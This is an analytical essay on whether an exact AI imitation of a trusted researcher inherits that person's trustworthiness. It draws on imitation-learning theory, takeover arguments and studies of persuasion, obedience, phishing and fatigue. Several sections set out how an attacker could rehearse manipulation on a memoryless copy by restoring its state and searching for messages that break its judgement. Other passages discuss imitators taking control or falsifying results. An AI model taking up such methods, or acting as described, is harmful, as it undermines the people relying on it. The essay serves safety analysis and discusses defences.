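# Would a perfect copy of a trusted person deserve the same trust? Inherited weaknesses and missing checks

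## Why would a perfect copy of a trusted person be trustworthy at all?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying a demonstrator, usually a person, instead of by working towards a goal or collecting rewards. Several AI safety researchers have seen it as a way to build powerful machines that people could rely on. The plan is to choose someone whose judgement and character we already trust, build a system that responds as that person would, and give it the work the person has no time for. If the imitation is good enough, our trust in the person should carry over to the machine. The idea appeals most in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), where outsiders struggle to check the work and so depend heavily on whoever does it.

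In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer gave an unusually concrete version of this idea in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had asked how anyone could justifiably trust an AI's opinions on alignment when people cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones. Clymer answered, more or less, that developers could simulate Yudkowsky. They would train an AI to faithfully reproduce him doing three months of work. Copies of that simulation would build and check one that could do six months of work, copies of the new one would build a twelve-month version, and the doubling would continue until the simulated researcher had decades to think. Because each step would go only slightly beyond familiar work, Clymer hoped that each generation would mainly have to check whether the next was only pretending to be faithful.

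One objection was that small errors might add up over many doublings. Clymer replied that a varied population of simulations could notice and repair one another's faults, though he did not know whether they would succeed. Another participant pointed out that some thinking has to happen in sequence, so ten people with three months each cannot always do what one person does in six. Yudkowsky doubted the first step, because he thought a machine able to imitate him convincingly would already be dangerous. Clymer did not expect safety to scale efficiently in this way either. He had made the scheme specific to find out where he and Yudkowsky disagreed.

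Clymer also gave a simpler case, without the chain. An AI company trains a system to simulate the members of its own safety team. The simulated researchers do the equivalent of several years' work, then recommend a course of action. Clymer argued that if the simulations are faithful, the company should take the advice, because it already has what the real team would have produced. The argument depends on that condition, so we can assume the simulations are completely faithful and see how much trust that would justify.

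### Two kinds of copy

Here, an exact copy of a person, the original, is a system that responds to any input with the same probability of each response as the original. Engineers could try to build one through behavioural imitation, in which a system learns from records of what the person said and did, or through whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique that would simulate the person's brain in detail.

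*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. This matters for trust because the most important situations, such as being offered a large bribe or facing an emergency, may not appear in the records at all. An *exact* copy would have to match the original in those situations too, however its makers built it.

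No perfect copy of a trusted person exists, even among the automated safety researchers now in use. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, run on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, and don't imitate any particular person. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

Emulation is further off. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain still has five years of data collection ahead, and questions remain about its feasibility.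 Copying a *particular* person is harder still. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick identifies measuring a living brain closely enough as the main barrier, ahead of computing power. But Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first human brain will probably be running on a computer within the next few decades.

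### The equivalence argument

The case for trusting an exact copy is that, given the same input, it is as likely to do harm as the original. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original gives response $y$ to input $x$, where $x$ is everything that reaches the person, including the message, the attached files and the conversation so far. The original's failure rate on that input, $r(x)$, is the sum of $p(y \mid x)$ over the responses that would do harm. An exact copy has the same $p(y \mid x)$ for every response, so it has the same failure rate.

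The argument works for any list of harmful responses, and it requires neither a theory of the person's values nor an inspection of the machine's internals. The copy also doesn't have to do the same thing as the original on the same day. If the original would approve a bad experiment one time in a thousand, so would the copy, though perhaps on a different occasion.

Work is a long chain of inputs and responses, of course, and each response affects what comes next. The argument survives this, at the price of one more assumption. Let $h_{<t}$ stand for everything that has happened before step $t$, $a_t$ for the action at that step, $o_t$ for what the world sends back, and $\mu$ for the odds with which the world sends it. The probability of a whole history is then

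$$P(\text{history}) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid h_{<t})\,\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t).$$

Replacing the person with a perfect copy leaves every $p$ unchanged. If every $\mu$ is also unchanged, then each possible history has the same probability as before, and so does any catastrophe. But every $\mu$ stays the same only if the world treats the copy as it would have treated the person, and perfect copying doesn't ensure that.

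The person's response "in the machine's situation" is a little hard to define, because people and machines receive their inputs differently. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano addresses this by imagining that the person operates the machine by remote control, so that both produce outputs in the same format. The person still has inputs that the machine lacks, such as a headache or a noise in the street. The machine then has to predict the person's behaviour from the inputs it has, with probabilities that are right on average over those it lacks.

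The main attraction of a perfect copy is that, in Christiano's words, it "never does anything you wouldn't do." Taken literally, this is a bit too strong, since the copy will also do things the person would do only very rarely. But the copy would not carry out an elaborate plot to take over the world unless the original person would.

Christiano nevertheless decided against mimicry, because real machines cannot copy people exactly and the guarantee does not hold for approximate copies. His example is a person who tries to stack blocks, succeeding in three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocking them over. A robot that needs ten seconds to stack the blocks can never reproduce the person's successes, but it can reproduce the failures almost perfectly. By several natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to fail every time. Michael Cohen, who has written a good deal in defence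 of imitation, disagreed in the discussion under his proposal, *Just Imitate Humans?* He answered that a good enough predictor would learn everything human that it was able to learn, and that wanting the robot to just solve the task amounts to wishing for safe AI by other means.

How close does an imitation need to be? Work that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, review gives a sense of how quickly small discrepancies can grow. If an imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per action in situations that the demonstrator would have reached, the standard bound on its errors over a task of $T$ steps grows as $T^2\varepsilon$, since one slip can lead into unfamiliar territory where more slips follow. With one error in 10,000 actions and a task of 100 steps, that comes to 1, where errors that stayed separate would come to 0.01. (This is a worst case,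 and in settings that allow recovery from mistakes a better training method brings the bound down to $T\varepsilon$.)

Cohen and colleagues then design an imitator with a stronger guarantee. It keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of those models assigns to it. Suppose one model has the demonstrator approving a request with probability 0.7 and refusing with 0.3, while another has 0.5 for each. The imitator approves with probability 0.5, refuses with 0.3, and asks the demonstrator to decide with the remaining 0.2. As it learns, the models' predictions become more similar and it asks less often. They prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded, even in a world that never restarts. In a toy simulation of a travel agency with fussy clients,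 the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The proof assumes that a correct model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator starts with. The bound is also weaker than the guarantee for an exact copy, under which the event would be exactly as likely as with the demonstrator.

An exact copy would also avoid some worries about the automated researchers that companies are building. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such agents make "alien mistakes" which human reviewers may not recognise, and that training on human approval concentrates their errors where reviewers are least likely to look. An exact copy of a human researcher would make human mistakes at the human rate. That is an improvement, but Bowkis and colleagues say that human alignment research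 also has undetected errors, and the copy would make the same kinds of errors.

### The argument about extinction

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply the equivalence argument to human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts. Since training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they conclude that it would very likely neither take control nor let everyone die.

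Their paper mainly answers six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking control of the whole. According to one, good prediction requires choices about what to think about, those choices serve the goal of accuracy, and anything with a goal will want control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part making the choices would have no reason to believe they affect anything outside the computation it belongs to. These disputes are about whether training yields a good imitation. If the copy is exact, none of the six arguments applies, because an imitator that went wrong in any of these ways would not be an exact copy.

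Cohen and Hutter argue that the risk of *extinction* from advanced imitators is small, which is a narrower claim than their title may suggest. They contrast this risk with the risk from long-term planning systems that developers train to be as competent as possible. They do not argue that an imitator would never leak a secret or falsify a result. Many humans have done such things, so a good imitation of a human might too.

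The historical evidence is also limited, because the fact that nobody has taken total control of humanity reflects what people are able to do as well as what they want. One copy working at human speed has the same limits as the original. But *Just Imitate Humans?* proposed recording a household of contented people at a keyboard, learning to reproduce their behaviour, and running very many such imitations, much faster than human speed, to stop others from building dangerous AI. Nobody has ever held that kind of power, and one reply to the proposal raised the worry that humans, and so their imitations, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. For a workforce like that, Cohen and Hutter's first premise offers little reassurance, so the argument depends mostly on the second. The second premise is plausible, but it rests on what we think people would do with such power.

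### What exact copying leaves open

The phrase "on the same inputs" has been doing a lot of work. To see how much, split the harm that a worker causes into its parts. Let $D(x)$ be the input distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation reaches the worker. Let $r(x)$ be the failure rate, as before. And let $c(x)$ be the chance that an external check (an audit, say, or a sceptical colleague) stops the harm once the worker has acted badly. The expected uncorrected harm per task is

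$$H = \sum_x D(x)\,r(x)\,\bigl(1 - c(x)\bigr).$$

This treats all harms as equally bad. If their severity differs, each term needs another factor for it. An exact copy has the same $r(x)$ as the original person, but $D(x)$ and $c(x)$ depend on the choices of the people who deploy it.

If a researcher does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and their organisation's checks stop 95% of those failures, harm gets through in 1 of every 20,000 tasks (1/1,000 × 0.05). An exact copy doing the same tasks without those checks would have the same character and fail just as often, but every failure would get through. Over a million tasks, that would mean 1,000 uncorrected failures instead of 50.

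This matters because the original usually earned trust through a good record. An employer who says that a researcher has hardly ever caused any damage is reporting something close to $H$, which includes the effect of the checks. To match that record without the checks, the copy would need a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, a rate the original never achieved alone.

Changes in the inputs can do as much damage. Suppose the researcher fails on 1 in 2,000 ordinary tasks but on 1 in 20 tasks where someone is actively trying to mislead them, and 1% of their tasks are hostile in this way. Their overall failure rate is then almost exactly the 1 in 1,000 of the example. If 20% of the copy's tasks are hostile, its overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but the effect only requires that people fail more often in some situations than in others.

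Checks also deter people before they act, which $c(x)$ does not capture. That effect belongs in $r(x)$, because the knowledge that someone will read the logs is part of the input. A copy that knows nobody will read them faces a different $x$ and behaves as the original would unobserved. The original's record at a well-run office may contain very little evidence about such behavior.

Clymer noted that how far one can trust human researchers depends on the law enforcement that holds them to account and on the voters who hold governments to account, and that the analysis soon becomes unmanageable. So he based his conditions for trusting AI agents on the assumption that they would replace people one for one in an otherwise unchanged organisation. In terms of the formula, he held the surroundings fixed so that he only had to compare behaviour. This is a sensible way to start, but a company that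 copies its best researcher to get a thousand of them working day and night is unlikely to leave the rest of the organisation as it was.

Even in the same surroundings, a perfect copy can be no more trustworthy than the original. If trustworthiness on a given input is the chance of *not* doing harm, $1 - r(x)$, then copying cannot raise it, because exact imitation does nothing to lower $r(x)$. Whatever would lead the person astray would lead the copy astray just as often, which is why Christiano has remarked that imitators inherit human vulnerabilities. Easier tasks or better checks would reduce the total harm, but they would do the same for the original.

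Researchers have made a similar argument about ability. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues say that imitation has many of the safety benefits of their own approach, but they see no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. Leike and colleagues also argue, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), that a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source. They add that imitators that have outperformed people typically did so by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. An exact copy cannot be more reliable than its original, because removing the original's lapses would change the probability of each response.

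## How easily can a careful person be persuaded to do harm, and what does copying add?

Christiano made his remark that imitators inherit human vulnerabilities in 2016, while writing about messages that make people behave badly. He was fairly sure such messages exist. Experience in computer security suggests that complicated systems usually have many weaknesses, and he expected the same of human judgement, which trickery, threats or sheer strangeness can undermine.

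How worrying this is depends on whether we measure how often a bad message turns up in ordinary work or, as Christiano preferred, how hard it would be for someone to find one. There may be a page of text that would turn a conscientious researcher into a saboteur, but we can live with that if finding it would take a million years. Copying a person doesn't change how many such messages exist, but it can make them much easier to find.

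### Magic phrases, compelling arguments and broken intuitions

Christiano gave three examples of what a bad message might be. One is a magic phrase, a string of words that makes the reader fail for no good reason. He imagined an agent that goes wrong whenever it reads "not playing solitaire." The agent doesn't know about the weakness, so it can't watch out for the words. In a harder version, it fails even if it only thinks of the phrase while guessing how a sentence will end. Nobody has found a phrase that does this to people. But FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised the possibility in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that humans also have inputs that make them fail, and that these are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and brains are hard to look inside. Experimenting on an exact copy would avoid most of that expense.

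An unreasonably compelling argument convinces people without giving them a good reason to be convinced. Christiano expected arguments made by other humans to make a sensible judge's beliefs more accurate, but he was less confident about arguments made by something much cleverer. He considered an argument bad if you would no longer think it should have persuaded you once you fully understood how it did. An argument might pass this test, pass again when you review your review, and so on. Christiano wasn't sure that such an argument should count as a trick, though he could imagine one that was plainly wrong.

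An appeal to a broken intuition exploits a judgement that the person can't break down into reasons. People can answer certain questions within twenty seconds but can't say any more about where their answers came from. Most of these answers may be fine, but a few are badly unreliable. In Christiano's example, someone panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational reply. An adversary could try to make an important decision depend on one of the unreliable answers.

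The argument so far is theoretical and doesn't establish how large $r(x)$ is for a real person facing a real manipulator. Psychologists and security researchers have measured several similar quantities.

### Changing people's minds

The best current evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

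The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

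The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that anyone who deploys a copy could defend it by limiting how much text a stranger can send it. Participants could also barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

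In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased giving by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading may be good for democracy, but it offers less protection against a single harmful act. If someone persuades a researcher to release a dangerous file, it doesn't help much if the researcher changes their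 mind months later.

An attacker with a copy of someone would also know that person unusually well, which might make persuasion easier. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short structured debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent without them 64.4% of the time.

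The paper originally reported that the personal facts had also made GPT-4 more persuasive than it was without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference still favours personalisation but is not statistically significant ($P = 0.07$), so the experiment does not settle whether knowing about the target helps. GPT-4 was also given only six demographic facts, whereas an exact copy would contain everything that affects how the person responds. Nobody has tested how much anything close to that would help a persuader.

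A more mundane danger for a researcher who works with AI assistants is accepting a wrong answer because it comes with a good explanation. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 participants AI answers with explanations. Participants reported almost as much trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in correct answers with ordinary ones. Highly educated and older participants were better calibrated, so a carefully chosen original might do better too. However, Fan and colleagues measured only reported trust, not any resulting harm.

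### Obeying orders

A person can also do wrong without changing their mind about anything. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as willingness to follow a legitimate authority's demands even when they conflict with one's own values. In Stanley Milgram's famous experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to punish another person's mistakes in a memory task with electric shocks, which rose in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other person was an actor and received no shocks.

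Most volunteers obeyed in only some versions of Milgram's experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of his conditions, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. Eight features of the set-up affected this rate, including how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far away the experimenter was, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. The failure rate $r(x)$ therefore varied a great deal with $x$, even though Milgram drew his volunteers from much the same population.

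For ethical reasons, later researchers have mostly avoided repeating the full procedure. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts, when the supposed victim first demands to be let out. In Milgram's experiments, most people who went past that point continued to the maximum voltage. Burger found that 70% of volunteers in his main condition were ready to continue, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable condition, so four decades of publicity had made little difference.

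Other studies found even higher rates of obedience. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, nearly all the volunteers in two groups of 20 followed every instruction, even though one group expected to receive shocks themselves later. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, a researcher reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers, roughly 3%, disobeyed orders in experiments that used real shocks.

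We can't use these percentages to estimate how often a safety researcher would betray their employer. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a scientific study, had some reason to think that a university would not let them seriously hurt anyone, and had no professional duty to refuse. A researcher who has spent years thinking about how AI could go wrong would have quite different habits. Still, the experiments show that ordinary people's conduct depends on who appears to be in charge. A copy that works through text can't check this in person. It has to infer who is in charge from its inputs, so whoever controls those inputs has some control over which authority the copy believes it is dealing with.

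### Clicking on links

Phishing tests have a big advantage over laboratory work, because employers run them on people doing their real jobs, who don't know which message is the test. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a large American healthcare organisation, who received simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training, which appeared whenever the employee clicked a bad link, or to a control group that saw only an error page.

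Phishing training reduced the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered much more. The least effective email fooled 1.8% of recipients, and the most effective fooled 30.8%. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated attack had to finish a short course before going back to normal work, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the whole workforce was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Since the success rates of individual emails ranged from zero to 36%, a run of weaker emails could explain part of the improvement. Ho and colleagues'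 randomised study is better evidence, though it tested training that people could close after a few seconds, as more than half did.

Clicking on a link is a lapse of attention, and hardly any of these employees meant to harm their employer. A careful original might also click less often than most. The trials are more informative about repeated attempts. Even when most people in a group resist any single message, most attackers' campaigns can still succeed against somebody, and over eight months most individuals clicked at least once.

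### The gap between belief and betrayal

None of these studies measures how often a conscientious person can be talked into knowingly betraying a serious duty, which is what we would most like to know. Participants lose nothing by shifting eight points on a policy question, and most people already regard donating to a children's charity as good. Milgram's experiment came closer, since many of the volunteers believed they were hurting someone, but it took place in a laboratory and gave them no time to sleep on the decision or ask a friend. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade real engineers to sabotage a real system, so direct evidence is likely to remain scarce.

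The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a respectable case in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are harder to fool than these experiments suggest. On his account, people compare new claims with what they already believe, weigh the reasons offered, and keep track of who has been reliable and whose interests conflict with their own. When these checks give them little reason to accept a claim, they tend to keep their existing beliefs. Mercier points to the weak record of propaganda, advertising and political campaigning at changing minds. He also argues that many of the strange beliefs people profess have little influence on what they do.

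Some of the results above fit this picture. Opinions drifted most of the way back within months, and in Salvi and colleagues' debates GPT-4's advantage was no longer statistically significant on the topics where opinion was strongest. The success of fact-heavy AI persuasion doesn't clearly count against Mercier's view either, because he thinks people *should* respond to reasons. But false claims persuaded Hackenburg and colleagues' participants about as effectively as true ones, which fits less well. People can weigh reasons sensibly and still go wrong if they can't check the facts, and a text conversation with a stranger gives them few ways to check.

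It is reasonable to guess that a careful, well-informed researcher would rarely give in to a single attempt at persuasion. A rate of one in a thousand may be too high or too low, and no study would settle it. But copying the researcher gives an attacker more attempts. It also weakens a defence that Mercier considers important, because a copy that forgets every conversation can't keep track of who has misled it.

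### Rehearsing on a copy

Suppose that an attacker's approach would work on the original one time in a thousand. Against the living person this is a bad plan, because it will almost certainly fail and the target will remember it. Now suppose the attacker can talk to an exact copy that starts afresh each time. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

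$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000. At 14 minutes per conversation, 5,000 attempts on one living person would take more than half a working year. An attacker running many copies at once could make them in an afternoon.

The equivalence argument holds for each of these conversations on its own but not for the whole series, because no living person would ever go through it. The copy is treated differently from the person, and the attacker can discard the failed attempts and keep the successful one.

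The independence assumption matters a good deal here, and Ho and colleagues' phishing data give a rough idea of how much. The click rate averaged about 12.7% per email, and each employee received around 7.5 emails. If every employee had been equally likely to click each time, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was 56%, partly because some people clicked repeatedly and others were unusually careful. The same caution applies to a single original whose character we don't know. If there is an even chance that a certain kind of approach could never work on this person, no number of repetitions will raise our estimate of the attacker's chance of success above 50%.

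The risk also depends on which copy the attacker is talking to. If the copy is at work, with the power to approve experiments or release files, one success in 5,000 conversations is one real harmful act. If the attacker is practicing on a private copy, a success harms nobody unless the attacker can repeat it on the real target. Whether that is possible depends on why the message worked. If every message has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of catching the person in an unlucky moment, the message that worked in practice will fail 999 times out of 1,000 on the real target. Suppose instead that one message in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. The formula gives the same 63% chance of a success within 1,000 random tries, but the attacker now has something like one of Christiano's magic phrases, which will also work on the original and on any other copy.

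The attacker can find out which situation they are in by sending the successful message again. If it works five times in a row, luck is no longer a believable explanation. Real weaknesses presumably lie between these extremes, with messages that succeed, say, one time in ten, and the attacker can find the better ones by rehearsing in private.

### Practising against someone's model

Researchers have already met a mild version of this problem in chess. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as a system trained on one person's behaviour to simulate that person in new situations. Researchers have built such models of particular chess players from records of their games, sometimes fairly few. Someone preparing for a tournament could play the model of their next opponent as often as they liked, set up positions to see how the opponent would handle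 them, and take back moves that didn't work to try others. They could even use a superhuman chess program to search for weaknesses that no human would think to test.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues extend the idea of rehearsing with a model of someone to job interviews, fundraising pitches and first dates, and compare it to being stuck in a time loop with the other person. Finding out what moves someone normally involves some risk, because they also learn about you. Rehearsing with a model removes that risk. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, *Mimetic models*, McIlroy-Young adds that repeated practice might let someone steer a conversation or convince the person of things they would not normally believe.

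These are predictions so far. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether playing against a model of a chess player is better preparation than studying that player's past games. Stronger evidence comes from programs that don't imitate anyone. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Evidently, a very strong player can have weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find but a dedicated search can. We don't yet know whether a person's judgement has weaknesses of that kind.

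An attacker who can take back moves needs far fewer tries. Suppose the target must accept five steps, each a little worse than the one before, and has a 1-in-10 chance of accepting each one. If any refusal ends the conversation, the whole sequence succeeds about once in 100,000 conversations. If the attacker can instead save the copy's state after each success and return to it after each refusal, the sequence takes only about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. In general, with $m$ steps that each succeed with probability $q$, the expected number of tries falls from $1/q^m$ conversations to $m/q$ single steps. A sequence found this way on a private practice copy may again have worked mostly by luck, but on a working copy the attacker ends up with a real worker who has agreed to all five steps.

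### What the calculation needs

An attacker needs access to the copy to rehearse. A copy that answers messages from the public gives everyone some access, but one working inside a single research group is exposed mainly to insiders and to anyone who can slip text into the files it reads. The attacker must also be able to tell when an attempt has worked, which is easy if the goal is to get a password and harder if it is to subtly worsen the copy's judgement about an experiment.

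The calculation also needs the copy to have *no memory* of earlier attempts. To see how much memory is worth, suppose that each attempt on a living person succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise has some chance of leading the target to report the attacker, which puts an end to the campaign. If $s$ is the overall probability that an attempt ends in a report, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

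$$\frac{p}{p + s}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $s = 0.05$, this probability is about 2%, however many times the attacker tries. The copy that forgets had a 99.3% chance of giving way within 5,000 attempts. Even 2% is probably too high for the living person, who would also become more suspicious after each failure, which would lower $p$.

Finally, there must be *no rate limit*. If the deployer allowed an outsider ten conversations a day, 1,000 attempts would take 100 days, which leaves time for somebody to notice. The deployer could also make up for the copy's lack of memory by logging conversations and opening each new one with a note about what the same person has tried before. An exact copy would respond to the note as the original would, presumably by becoming more guarded. A general warning that attackers may have rehearsed would help less, because an attacker could include the same warning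 when rehearsing.

These measures all depend on the deployer controlling every running copy. Someone who stole the copy and ran it on their own computers could try as many messages as they could pay for, then send the most successful one to the deployed copy or the original, where it would count as a first attempt.

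## Would a copy repeat the errors that fatigue and motivated reasoning cause?

Careful people make mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. They misread a log at the end of a long day, answer the same question differently a month later, or talk themselves into the conclusion they were hoping for. An exact copy is as likely as the original to do any of this on the same input. But unlike an employer of people, whoever runs the copy can restart it from a moment when it was fresh, and can ask it the same question many times without it remembering the earlier times.

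To see which mistakes this would help with, suppose the question has a numerical answer, such as the chance that a new AI system will deceive its users. We can break down any one answer as

$$\text{answer} = \text{truth} + b + s + e.$$

The systematic bias $b$ is how far off the person's answers are on average when the person is rested. The extra shift from a passing state such as tiredness is $s$, and $e$ is the random scatter among answers the person gives in the same state. Restarting the copy rested can remove $s$, and averaging many answers shrinks $e$. Neither reduces $b$, because the same bias affects every answer.

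This division separates, though not perfectly, the errors that the owner of a copy can do something about from the ones that come with the person. Tiredness may make someone's answers more scattered as well as shift them, and $b$ differs from question to question, so a person can be careful when judging chemistry and very unreliable when judging their own children.

### Tired doctors

Hospitals are a good place to study fatigue because the work is skilled, the shifts are long and mistakes matter. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns (first-year doctors) in two intensive care units of a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, every other shift lasted at least 24 hours. The alternative limited shifts to about 16 hours. Each intern worked one schedule in each unit, assigned at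 random. Observers followed the interns day and night, and two doctors who didn't know which schedule an intern was on then classified each suspected error.

Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and about 100 on the schedule with shorter shifts. Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule, but there were only 24 of them on that schedule and 3 on the other. The rate of preventable harm to patients did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to detect a moderate difference. Across both schedules, staff intercepted 141 of the interns' 267 serious errors before they reached a patient. In one case, an intern's calculation of a patient's fluid balance was off by a factor of 100, and a nurse noticed that the patient seemed overloaded with fluid.

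If these results carry over, a copy that started every task rested would avoid some errors but probably not most. Interns on the shorter shifts still made serious errors at about three quarters of the rate on traditional shifts. Fatigue probably caused some of those errors too, since 16 hours is a long time to work and Landrigan and colleagues say the interns still had more lapses of attention than fully rested people would.

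A follow-up trial in six American children's intensive care units, reported in 2020, again compared shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of at most 16. Doctors on the shorter shifts slept more and did better on tests of alertness and attention, but they made serious errors more often, about 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79 on the longer shifts. With shorter shifts, the error rate rose in three units, stayed about the same in two, and fell by roughly three quarters in one.

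Workload may explain much of this. The Boston hospital had added a fourth intern to cover the shorter shifts, but in the later trial the average number of patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8. This explanation is tentative because the results depended on how the researchers adjusted for workload. Shorter shifts appeared to nearly halve errors under one method but increase them by about a third under another.

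Even the effect of shorter shifts on tiredness is uncertain. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, includes one randomised trial in which doctors on shorter shifts were less sleepy and had fewer lapses of attention. Other trials in the review found no difference in fatigue or alertness. Another study in the review found changes in doctors' thinking after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift.

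A copy's owner could easily make the same trade as those children's hospitals. Because the copy never needs to go home, the owner may be tempted to give it extra work. If the original makes more mistakes with nine files open than with seven, the copy will too, even when it isn't tired.

### Hungry judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the most famous study of tired decision-makers, analysed 1,112 parole rulings in Israel. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Within a session, the share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero, and after a break it returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

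That reading holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned that assumption after interviewing people involved in the hearings and collecting data from 12 more hearing days. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer.

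Approvals could also fall before a break without fatigue or an unfair case order. In the original data, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of the simulated cases end favourably, only about 13% of the cases that fit would do so. Most of the last cases before a break are therefore refusals, and the long case that the judge put off opens the next session. The simulated approval rate fell about as steeply as the real one.

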